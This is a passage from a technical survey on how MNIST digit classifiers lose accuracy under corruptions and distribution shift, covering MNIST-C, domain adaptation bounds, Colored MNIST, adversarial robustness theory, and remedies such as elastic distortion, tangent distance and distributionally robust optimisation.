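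More severe corruption can also change which digit an image appears to show. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) includes a 5 whose two gaps fill with impulse noise until it looks like an 8, and a 4 whose top closes with shot noise until it resembles a 9. These examples come from several severities, so we can't tell from them how many such images the released MNIST-C contains.

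### What one tuned severity can measure

Mu and Gilmer chose the corruption severities to expose weaknesses in convolutional networks, so the 9.3% error rate partly reflects that choice. It does not estimate how often a classifier would fail on damaged digits in practice, where most damage may be milder. If anything, the choice should have put plain convolutional networks at a disadvantage against other designs such as ABS, which makes the plain network's lead over ABS and the capsule network more convincing.

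MNIST-C also has only one severity per corruption, so it can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as a corruption gets stronger. If thresholds cause the failures on brightness, accuracy should stay high while the background is below the threshold and then drop sharply. A series of severities could test this, and the published code can produce one for at least some corruptions. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports that the released images have a single severity, while the code offers five for shot noise. The *MNISTC* documentation for the software library TorchUncertainty also notes that the dataset has no severity levels.

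### Later work and a second "MNIST-C"

Nobody seems to have published a table of accuracy on the original 15 corruptions in 2025 or 2026. Recent papers use the corruptions for other purposes. For example, *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) uses all 15 to compare ways of estimating a network's uncertainty.

Islam and colleagues used the same 15 corruption types to produce datasets with realistic labelling mistakes. They ran four classifiers, including LeNet-5 and a vision transformer, on the corrupted digits. Eleven types had three severities each and the other four had one, which gave 37 combinations. The researchers dropped seven that caused hardly any uncertainty. Over the remaining 30, average disagreement with the correct labels ranged from 5.9% to 71.5%, so the average error rate depends heavily on which corruptions and severities researchers choose.

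Impulse noise and brightness also made the classifiers wrongly answer 8 more often, and rotation made them wrongly answer 2 more often. The extra 8s may occur because both impulse noise and brightness add light to the background, and an 8 has more ink than most digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, brightness hardly changed how often the classifiers gave each answer, so a corruption's effect on photographs is weak evidence about its effect on digits.

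Siahkali and colleagues studied programs that answer with a set of possible digits instead of one. Each program uses labelled ordinary digits to set how inclusive its answers are, so that they contain the right digit at a guaranteed rate, here 80%. The researchers then changed contrast and brightness, moved the digits and added noise, all at once. With moves of up to 2 pixels along each axis, the sets contained the right digit 72% of the time. This fell to 24% with moves of up to 8 pixels and correspondingly stronger changes of the other kinds. Ink that left one side of the image reappeared on the other, so some of the most altered digits may have been unreadable.

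*RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) also uses the name MNIST-C, but for a different collection, so scores on the two aren't comparable. It applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to MNIST at five severities each. Only six of these are also in Mu and Gilmer's set: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness. Zhang's collection leaves out translation and Canny edges, the two corruptions on which the plain network did worst. Zhang also uses a different baseline, an AlexNet whose convolutional layers were trained on photographs and then kept fixed.

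RECAP feeds an image of a digit into a randomly connected, untrained network and compares the resulting pattern of activity with a stored template for each digit. Its relative mean corruption error is 34.1%, compared with 52.1% for a fully connected network and 99.9% for ResNet-18. This measure subtracts each classifier's error on unaltered digits before making the comparison, so it leaves out RECAP's higher error rate on those digits, which is 11.7%, compared with 1.9% for the fully connected network and 0.9% for ResNet-18.

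For a rough calculation, suppose corruption adds $L$ points to the baseline's error rate, and each model's ratio is the same for every corruption. RECAP's error rate is then $11.7 + 0.341L$, and the fully connected network's is $1.9 + 0.521L$, so RECAP makes fewer errors only if $L$ is above 54 points. If corruption added 30 points to the baseline, RECAP would misread 21.9% of the digits and the fully connected network 17.5%, despite RECAP's better score. Zhang acknowledges the trade-off and doesn't present RECAP as a replacement for accurate classifiers on clean images.

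*uTHCD-C* (2026), the closest recent comparison of standard networks, uses handwritten Tamil characters. It divides each network's error on corrupted images by that of a reference network, VGG16-BN, without subtracting the error on clean images. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had the lowest score at 0.75, followed by Swin, a vision transformer, at 0.83. ShuffleNet scored 1.55 and MnasNet 1.85, although both classified more than 97% of the clean characters correctly.

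## Theoretical explanations of the accuracy loss

The experiments on digits measure how much accuracy classifiers lose, but most can't show why. Researchers have proposed several general explanations, and the digit results support some better than others.

### What a test score guarantees

If a classifier misreads a share $\nu$ of $n$ test images, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on further images from the same source is approximately

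$$\nu \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{n}}$$

The formula assumes that the test images are independent draws from one source, so its margin of error applies only to that source. A million more test digits in MNIST's style would narrow the margin for a 1% error rate from 0.2 percentage points to 0.02, but they would not limit how high the error rate could be on photographs of house numbers.

A classifier's test error partly predicts its error on a new source of digits if some of those digits resemble the test images. Suppose 95% of them do and 5% are of some other kind. A classifier with a 1% test error misreads 1% of the first group, which is 0.95% of all the digits. It could misread anywhere from none to all of the second group, so its overall error rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how the second group relates to the training images.

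The digit results fit this account. Accuracy barely changed on the recovered MNIST test digits but fell sharply on the Swedish church records.

### A bound on the error in a new collection

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, related the two error rates for tasks with two classes. For every classifier $h$ in a set $H$, they proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

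- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the source and target collections.
- $H$ contains every classifier that training could produce, such as all networks of one design.
- $d(S,T)$ is the divergence between the collections. For any two classifiers in $H$, count how often they disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2.
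- $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. Call that best joint classifier $h^*$.

The proof has three steps.

1. On a target image, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on target images.
2. By the definition of $d$, they disagree on target images at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often than on source images.
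3. On a source image, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two error rates of $h^*$ combined in $\lambda$.

A program can estimate the divergence without digit labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images and measuring its error rate $e$. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) uses the estimate $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it is always right.

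If a classifier in $H$ can tell the collections apart perfectly, the divergence is 2, which adds 100 percentage points to the bound and makes it uninformative. Even a moderate divergence makes the bound nearly useless. If the source error and $\lambda$ are both 1%, the bound can guarantee a target error of at most 5% only if half the divergence is at most 3 percentage points. By the estimate above, the classifier that separates the collections must then be wrong at least 48.5% of the time. Few pairs of digit collections are that similar. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so a classifier can recognise almost every SVHN photograph by checking one corner.

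However, a loose bound doesn't mean a classifier will fail. If someone raised every black pixel in MNIST by one grey level out of 255, a program could separate the altered images from the originals perfectly, but a classifier's accuracy would hardly change. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) describes a general case in which the collections have no images in common but one classifier is the best choice for all of them. A learner that always outputs this classifier needs no training collections, although the paper's upper bound on the number needed can be very large.

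The bound can also help interpret a measured loss. The network trained on both MNIST and the Swedish digits made about 73 errors on 10,000 MNIST and 1,000 Swedish test images. However those errors divide between the collections, the two error rates add up to at most 7.3%, so $\lambda$ is at most 7.3% for this design. The network trained on MNIST alone had error rates of about 1% on MNIST and 41% on the Swedish digits. If the bound carries over to ten classes, half the divergence must be at least 33 points. The small $\lambda$ shows that one network can read both collections, so they don't need incompatible rules, but training on MNIST alone doesn't produce such a network.

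### Bounds calculated for digits

Researchers rarely calculate these bounds. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 papers and found none that had computed its whole bound. They then tried four of the more practical bounds on an easy task, distinguishing the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

The source and target were both mixtures of MNIST and MNIST-M, the version with colour photographs blended in. MNIST-M supplied 1/12 of the zeros in the source, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines. The target received the remaining images. Every kind of image in the target therefore also occurred in the source, and none was more than 11 times as common in the target as in the source. Weighting each source error correctly then makes the average source error equal to the target error.

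Even so, all four bounds were above 100% for a version of LeNet-5. They include a term that grows as training moves the network's weights away from a starting point chosen in advance, and the weights of a deep network move a long way. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced this term by using part of the training data to choose a better starting point and the rest to calculate the bounds. Some of the bounds then became tight.

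The tightest bound needed target labels. The best bound that didn't need them required knowing the right weights exactly, and it also required overlap between the datasets, which SVHN and MNIST lack. It applied to the average over many randomly drawn networks, not to any one of them.

If the bound explained the losses between digit collections, pairs with a larger divergence should lose more accuracy. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of bound to more than two classes and tested this prediction. On digits, the rank correlation between the estimated divergence and the actual gap in error was only 0.15, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Using a divergence tailored to the trained classifier raised the correlation to 0.23. Across all the collections tested, which also included text and photographs of objects,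 the two correlations were 0.54 and 0.58. The low values for digits may partly reflect poor estimates of the divergence, since measuring it exactly would mean searching every pair of networks.

The bound also can't explain why accuracy depends on which dataset is the source and which is the target. Swapping the two leaves both the divergence and $\lambda$ unchanged, so only the source error can differ. Yet digit classifiers transfer much better from SVHN to MNIST than from MNIST to SVHN.

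### Similar images with different labels

The bound is informative only if both the divergence and $\lambda$ are small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if only one of these conditions is assumed, no method can guarantee success without labelled target images, even if the correct label for any given image is the same in both collections.

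In one of their examples, each "image" is a single number. Six source points, all labeled 0, lie at odd multiples of a small distance, and six target points, all labeled 1, lie at the even multiples in between. Each classifier is a threshold that outputs 1 below some value and 0 above it. A threshold that gets every source point right gets at least five of the six target points wrong. As the points become more numerous and closer together, the divergence approaches zero, but $\lambda$ approaches 100%.

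No point occurs in both collections, so no point has a different label in each. The same is true of almost any two sets of scanned digits, because two scans rarely match in all 784 pixels. Assuming that $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged therefore guarantees very little unless we also assume that similar images have similar labels.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that making source and target features look alike can't create labels for kinds of images about which the source contains no information. This fits the failure of domain-adversarial training from MNIST to SVHN, and the trials in which target accuracy fell while the features became more alike. Adaptation can still succeed without a guarantee, and has reached 94% accuracy from SVHN to MNIST, although the two collections are easy to tell apart.

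### Shortcut learning and Colored MNIST

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people would use it. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that works in the training images but stops working elsewhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of MNIST, called Colored MNIST, in which the shortcut is known. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the settings:

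1. Label digits 0–4 as class 0 and digits 5–9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%, so that even a perfect reader of digits would match only 75% of the labels.
3. Give each image one of two colours, red or green, according to its final label, but swap the colour in some images.
4. Swap the colour in 20% of the images in the first training collection, 10% in the second and 90% in the test collection.

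Colour therefore predicts the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Shape predicts it 75% of the time in all three sets. The table shows the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues measured alongside those of ideal rules.

| Classifier | Training collections | Test collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant training | 70.8% | 66.9% |
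| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule using colour alone | 85% | 10% |
| Ideal rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training works as intended here, since it aims for accuracy on the pooled training images. When colour and shape disagree in those images, colour is more likely to be right, by odds of $(0.85/0.15)/(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.9 to 1. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow colour every time and ignore shape, which scores 10% on the test. The network scored 17.1%, so it probably still used shape a little.

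Invariant training keeps the two training collections separate and looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in both. In its practical form, it minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi) + \beta\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's score, $R^e$ is the average loss in collection $e$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether making every score slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in that collection.

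If a network follows colour with 85% confidence, its confidence is too high in the first collection, where colour is right 80% of the time, and too low in the second, where colour is right 90% of the time. The derivative is about 0.09 in size in both collections, with opposite signs. A network that follows shape with 75% confidence has no penalty, because shape is right 75% of the time in both collections. The penalty for following colour is very small because the derivative is squared, so with the usual logarithmic loss, $\beta$ must be above about 19 for the shape network to have the lower total loss.

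Invariant training can reject a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength varies between the training collections. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested the method on another coloured MNIST, with two colours for each label. In one trial, the two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one collection and 40:60 in the other. Invariant training did no better than ordinary training, while a classifier given grey images worked perfectly. If no two labels shared a colour, colour identified the label without error in both collections, so the method could not reject it as a shortcut. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical form of the method also failed in other cases, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unreliable one.

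Colored MNIST shows that a network will rely on a shortcut that predicts the label better than shape does. It doesn't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary MNIST, where hardly any labels are wrong and shape predicts nearly all of them. A shortcut there would have to be a cruder property of the shape itself, such as the number of bright pixels. Some results fit this, including the more frequent answers of 8 when noise or brightness adds light to the background. But the plain network in the MNIST-C trials averaged 95% accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions, which would be surprising if it relied mainly on crude cues.

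Arjovsky and colleagues also criticise the mixing of writers in MNIST, because it discarded information about which features stay reliable across groups of writers. Yadav and Bottou traced each digit to its writer, so researchers could now separate the employees' digits from the students' and treat them as two training collections.

### Careful ordinary training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written *Invariant Risk Minimization*, soon questioned whether special methods were needed. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven groups of image collections. They left out each collection in turn, trained on the others in its group and tested on the one left out. With careful tuning, ordinary training did as well as the best published methods.

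One of the seven is Rotated MNIST, in which each collection contains digits rotated by a different angle. The table gives the accuracy on each angle for a classifier trained only on the other five.

| Hidden angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 93.5% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% |

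The comparison isn't quite fair, because the usual version of this test rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided all of MNIST among the six angles. Their networks trained on many more digits but were also tested on new ones.

In both rows, accuracy is about 99% when the hidden angle lies between two training angles, and lower at 0° and 75°, which fall outside the training range. A network trained the ordinary way misreads 4.4% of the digits at 0° and 3.3% at 75°. Varied training images therefore help most with changes that fall inside their range.

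On Colored MNIST, the result depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings. When they used images like the training images to choose the settings, ordinary and invariant training both averaged about 52% accuracy over the three collections. When they used the hidden collection, invariant training led by about 10 points. Invariant training can therefore learn to use shape, but a user cannot recognise the settings that achieve this, because networks that rely on colour score higher on the training collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

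### Underspecification

Sometimes a classifier can fit the training images equally well using the right feature or the wrong one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term underspecification for cases where the same training procedure can produce many models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use. Even the random initial weights can determine which of these models training produces.

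When a linear classifier is trained on MNIST, for example, each change to the weight for pixel $i$ is proportional to that pixel's value $x_i$. The corner pixels are 0 in every training image, so their weights keep their random initial values unless training also shrinks all weights (weight decay). Two classifiers that differ only in these weights give identical answers on every MNIST image. If the background is brightened, the corner weights affect the scores, and the two classifiers can give different answers.

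*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) includes a proof that separates this case from a mere shortage of data. Suppose a learner chooses among $M$ possible rules, one of which is correct everywhere, and every two rules disagree on at least a share $\alpha$ of the images from the training source. The probability that $n$ training images fail to reveal some disagreement is at most

$$M(M-1)(1-\alpha)^n$$

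Suppose a learner chooses among 1,000 rules, one of which is correct, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of images from the training source on which any two rules disagree. If $\alpha$ = 0.1%, about 18,400 training images are enough to bring the chance that some two rules agree on all of them below 1%. When the images do separate the rules, the learner finds the correct one, which also works on a different source. But if two rules agree on every image the training source can produce, $\alpha$ is zero, and no number of training images can separate them.

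D'Amour and colleagues experimented mainly on photographs, medical data and text, and the evidence from digits is only indirect. In the MNIST-C trials, two networks of the same design had nearly equal accuracy on unaltered digits but differed by 21 points on brightened ones. However, the two networks had trained on different kinds of adversarial examples. A direct test would be to train one network design many times from different random starting weights and compare the spread of scores on MNIST with the spread on each corruption.

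By contrast, *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) concludes that learning within the training collections determines accuracy outside them. It derives a bound on the error in a new collection from the number of training collections and the number of images in each. The capsule network doesn't fit a simple version of this claim, since it was the most accurate of six models on unaltered digits but had the lowest average accuracy on MNIST-C. However, it was trained on a single collection, and the bound is tight only for many collections with many images in each.

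### The number of examples that robustness requires

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) give a different reason why accurate classifiers fail on adversarial examples. Learning to resist every small change can take many more training images than learning to classify unaltered ones. They prove this for two artificial sources of data.

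In a simple form of the first explanation, an image of class $y = +1$ is a fixed pattern of $d$ pixels, each +1 or −1, and an image of class $y = -1$ is the reverse pattern. Each pixel then receives random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner estimates the pattern by multiplying each training image by its label and averaging the results. It classifies a new image by whether the image more closely resembles the estimate or its reverse.

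With 784 pixels and $\sigma = 3$, the noise in each pixel is three times as large as the signal. By a rough calculation, one training image is enough for an error rate of about 0.2%. The estimate is wrong at many pixels, but the small contributions from all 784 add up in the right direction. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3, the error rate rises to about 24%, because the attacker gains from every weight in the estimate, including those that are only noise. Averaging four training images brings the error rate under attack back down to about 0.2%.

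A factor of four is modest, but the factor grows with the size of the image. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for every learning method, the number of images needed for robustness grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ when the limit on the change is fixed and the noise is near the highest level at which one image is enough for ordinary accuracy.

The second source has only black and white pixels, with values of +1 or −1. Each pixel matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One training image is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs a number of images roughly proportional to $d$ to resist small changes. A nonlinear classifier can avoid needing the extra images by first rounding every pixel to +1 or −1. If the attacker can change each pixel by less than 1, no pixel changes sign, so rounding undoes the attack completely and one training image is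 enough.

MNIST resembles the second source because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. The theory therefore predicts that rounding gives a digit classifier considerable resistance to small changes in each pixel without extra data or adversarial training. Schott and colleagues' results for rounding are consistent with this prediction. Schmidt and colleagues found that networks with a built-in threshold needed fewer MNIST images to reach a given level of robustness. On CIFAR-10 photographs, where thresholds don't help in this way, adversarially trained networks resisted attacks much better on their training images than on test images.

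This explanation covers only attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and rounding gave no protection under an L2 limit. The theory also does not cover new writers or new cameras, because it assumes that the unaltered test images come from the same source as the training images.

### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect two kinds of failure that researchers usually study separately. Suppose the images that a classifier misreads lie beyond a flat boundary at an L2 distance $r$ from a correctly classified digit. If someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, the noisy image crosses the boundary with probability

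$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The same expression gives the certified radius in randomised smoothing.

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ on each of 784 pixels has a typical L2 size of 8.4. If this noise causes an error 1% of the time, the decision boundary is only 0.7 from the original image. A change of size 0.7 in the right direction is therefore enough to cause an error, even though random noise twelve times as large rarely causes one. For the boundary to be 1.5 away, the error rate under noise would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million.

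Real boundaries are curved, but a theorem about normal distributions limits how much curvature can increase the distance to errors. If a classifier misreads a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate, the typical noisy copy is therefore no further from an error with a curved boundary than with a flat one. Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula also gave a good estimate of the distance from unaltered photographs to the nearest error. On this account, the errors that a classifier already makes on noisy images are enough to explain adversarial examples.

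Ordinary training with noise should therefore help only a little. Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.01% removes 99% of the errors but moves the boundary only from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations away. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similarly small benefit on MNIST, although they used a different kind of noise.

Several MNIST networks contradict the converse, that a network with real resistance to adversarial examples should also make fewer errors in noise. In the MNIST-C trials, the adversarially trained networks did far worse than the plain network on impulse noise, although the formula for normally distributed noise doesn't strictly apply to that corruption. Ford and colleagues also treat MNIST as a special case, because a threshold can protect a network against small changes to each pixel without making it more accurate in noise generally.

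## Trials of remedies

A remedy usually helps only with the kind of alteration it was designed for. Correct preprocessing puts a badly converted drawing into MNIST's format, but it doesn't help the classifier recognize a form of 7 that was missing from the training images. Most other remedies change the training images, the classifier's design or how its answers are used. Several of their best-known results come from the ordinary MNIST test, which doesn't measure accuracy on altered digits.

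### Elastic distortion

Data augmentation adds digit shapes that the training set lacks. Moving, rotating, slanting or resizing a digit changes all its strokes in the same way, but a person who writes the same digit twice also bends the strokes differently. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt attributed this variation to small uncontrolled oscillations of the hand muscles and imitated it with elastic distortion. Their paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), gives the following steps.

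1. Draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for every pixel, one for a horizontal displacement and one for a vertical displacement.
2. Smooth both sets of numbers by replacing each number with a weighted average of those around it. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels.
3. Multiply the smoothed numbers by a constant $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the distortion.
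4. For each pixel of the new image, go to the displaced position in the original and read the grey level there. Positions outside the original count as background.

The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the fourth step interpolates a grey level from the four surrounding pixels. Suppose the upper two have values 3 and 7, the lower two have values 5 and 9, and the position is three quarters of the way across and halfway down. Three quarters of the way from 3 to 7 is 6, and three quarters of the way from 5 to 9 is 8. Halfway between 6 and 8 is 7, the new grey level.

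The amount of smoothing determines the kind of distortion. With almost no smoothing, neighbouring pixels move in unrelated directions and the strokes break up. With heavy smoothing, the whole digit moves together, as in a translation. The best results came from $\sigma = 4$ and $\alpha = 34$ on images of 29 by 29 pixels. By a rough calculation, these settings displace a typical point by a little over one pixel along each axis. Neighbouring points move almost identically, while points eight pixels apart move much less alike, so a stroke bends without breaking.

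These are the error rates on the official MNIST test images, where "affine" means moving, rotating, slanting and similar changes:

| Network | No distortion | Affine | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 800 units | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Elastic distortion removed more than half of the fully connected network's errors. For the convolutional network, switching from affine to elastic distortion reduced errors by about 20 in 10,000 images. If the counts were exactly 60 errors with affine distortion and 40 with elastic, the difference would pass Yadav and Bottou's test for paired comparisons even if the two networks shared no errors. Because of rounding, however, the true difference could be as small as 11 images, so it is uncertain whether it would pass.

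Simard and colleagues found that distorted copies help a network read new digits from MNIST's two groups of writers. They did not test these networks on altered digits, and their results don't show how much the copies would help with a tilted phone photograph or digits from a third group of writers.

Other trials did measure augmentation on altered digits, and it helped most when the training included the alteration used in the test, as with Engstrom's moved and rotated digits and Grabowski's small exam letters. In the MNIST-C trial, training on 30 corruptions helped little with one that was not among them. Augmentation doesn't slow classification, but someone has to guess in advance which alterations to include.

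### Tangent distance

A classifier that compares images can also allow for small alterations when comparing them. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992) did this for translation, rotation, scaling, shearing and changes in line thickness.

As a digit turns, its pixel values trace a curve through the space of all images. Ideally, the program would measure the shortest distance between the curves of two digits. Simard and colleagues explain that this is hard because the curves have no formula in general and a search for the closest points can get stuck. For example, when a 3 slides upwards, the pixel at its top middle switches between black and white several times as the three horizontal strokes pass.

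They therefore replaced each curve with its tangent, the straight line that touches it at the original image. In a simplified version that adjusts only the stored digit $p$, the squared distance to a new image $x$ is

$$D(x,p) = \min_{a}\ \Big\lVert x - p - \sum_k a_k t_k \Big\rVert_2^2$$

where $t_k$ is the rate at which the pixels change under alteration $k$, and $a_k$ is the amount of that alteration. Finding the best amounts is an ordinary least-squares problem.

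A row of six pixels, 0 1 2 1 0 0, illustrates how large a move the approximation can handle. Subtracting each pixel's right neighbour from its left neighbour and halving the result gives the tangent for a move to the right: −½, −1, 0, 1, ½, 0.

| Row after the move | Distance moved | Squared pixel distance | Best $a$ | Squared tangent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ½ 1½ 1½ ½ 0 | ½ pixel | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
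| 0 0 1 2 1 0 | 1 pixel | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0 0 0 1 2 1 | 2 pixels | 10.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |

For moves of up to one pixel, the tangent estimates the size of the move correctly and removes over 60% of the squared distance. For a two-pixel move it removes only 16%, because the straight line no longer follows the curve.

Tangent distance had an error rate of 1.1% on MNIST, according to the 2003 paper. Yadav and Bottou's ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of 2.95%, though differences in preprocessing may account for part of the gap. A fully connected network trained on affine copies also reached 1.1%, so augmentation could give a similar benefit without a special distance. Both 1.1% figures again come from unaltered test digits.

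Tangent distance is slow because the program has to search a large store of digits for each new image. Simard, in *Efficient Computation of Complex Distance Metrics Using Hierarchical Filtering*, made it faster by searching successively smaller subsets of the store. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 2006) covers both tangent distance and a related method, tangent propagation, which moves the work into training. Tangent propagation penalises a network whose output changes when the image moves along a tangent.

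### Rotation-equivariant and capsule networks

A convolutional network already has one alteration partly built in, since its feature maps move with the digit. Cohen and Welling extended this property to rotation in 2016. A network $f$ is equivariant to rotation if rotating the image changes its features in a known way:

$$f(Rx) = R'f(x)$$

Here $R$ rotates the image and $R'$ rotates and rearranges the feature maps. To get this property for quarter turns, the first layer applies each filter in four orientations and keeps all four maps. Later layers rotate their filters in the same way and track which map belongs to which orientation. At the end, the network takes the largest response over the four orientations, which makes its answer invariant.

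One test used a version of rotated MNIST with digits at random angles, 12,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 5.03%, and an equivariant network of similar size had 2.28%. Both networks trained on rotated digits, so the comparison shows how much the equivariant design helps when the training images are already rotated, but not how much it would help after training on upright digits alone. The design guarantees equivariance only for quarter turns, so the network has to learn the angles in between.

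Computing every map in four orientations takes extra work. Full rotation invariance can also remove useful information, because orientation is the main difference between many sixes and nines. The design does not protect against a brighter background or an unfamiliar form of 7.

Capsule networks are meant to handle a wider range of geometric changes. Each capsule is a small group of units that together output a vector. The vector's length indicates whether a feature is present, and its direction can describe the feature's position, slant or thickness. Each capsule predicts the outputs of capsules in the next layer, and a routing step strengthens the connections whose predictions match. When a 4 is tilted, the predictions from its strokes should still match on the position and angle of the whole digit.

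In 2017, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton trained a capsule network and an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST digits placed at random positions in a larger frame, then tested both on affNIST, which contains MNIST digits with small affine changes. The two networks had nearly equal accuracy on moved digits, about 99.2%, but on affNIST the capsule network scored 79% and the ordinary one 66%.

The comparison is useful because both networks started with equal accuracy, but the capsule network still misread a fifth of the altered digits. Its advantage was also limited to geometric alterations. On MNIST-C, a capsule network beat the plain network on translation but did much worse on average.

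### Distributionally robust optimisation

Instead of the average loss over the training images, distributionally robust optimisation minimises the average loss over the worst source of images within a chosen set $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\min_w\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(y, F(x,w))\big]$$

The choice of $\mathcal{B}$ determines which shifts the training covers. One common choice limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training source, which means reweighting the training images. The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and $\tau$ depends on the limit. If $\tau$ is 1, an image with a loss of 2.1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. Reweighting could help with crossed sevens if the training set contains a few, but it can't create a noisy digit when every training digit is clean.

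Another choice, based on the Wasserstein distance, lets the images themselves change but limits how far they move on average. It covers more shifts, but the worst case is hard to compute, and common approximations can allow images that look nothing like digits.

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a generative model to keep the altered images plausible. For digits, the model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image to a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds it. Training alternates between two tasks:

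1. Adjust the decoder so that its images raise the classifier's loss, while keeping its error in rebuilding ordinary training digits below a limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Train the classifier on the images that the adjusted decoder produces.

A penalty enforces the limit. It grows when the rebuilding error exceeds $\varepsilon$ and shrinks when the error is below it.

Wen and Yang trained networks on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested them on images with noise, including smooth, cloud-like Perlin noise, on images with parts cut out, and on USPS digits. They trained one comparison network on digits with slight Gaussian noise, a form of augmentation that takes little computation.

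| Test images | Ordinary training | Slight noise added | KL reweighting | Wasserstein | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 85.6% | 79.0% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 65.9% | 81.7% | 70.3% | 74.2% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, Perlin noise | 67.2% | 79.7% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 81.5% |
| MNIST, cut-outs | 59.3% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| USPS, no added damage | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 65.5% | 71.8% |

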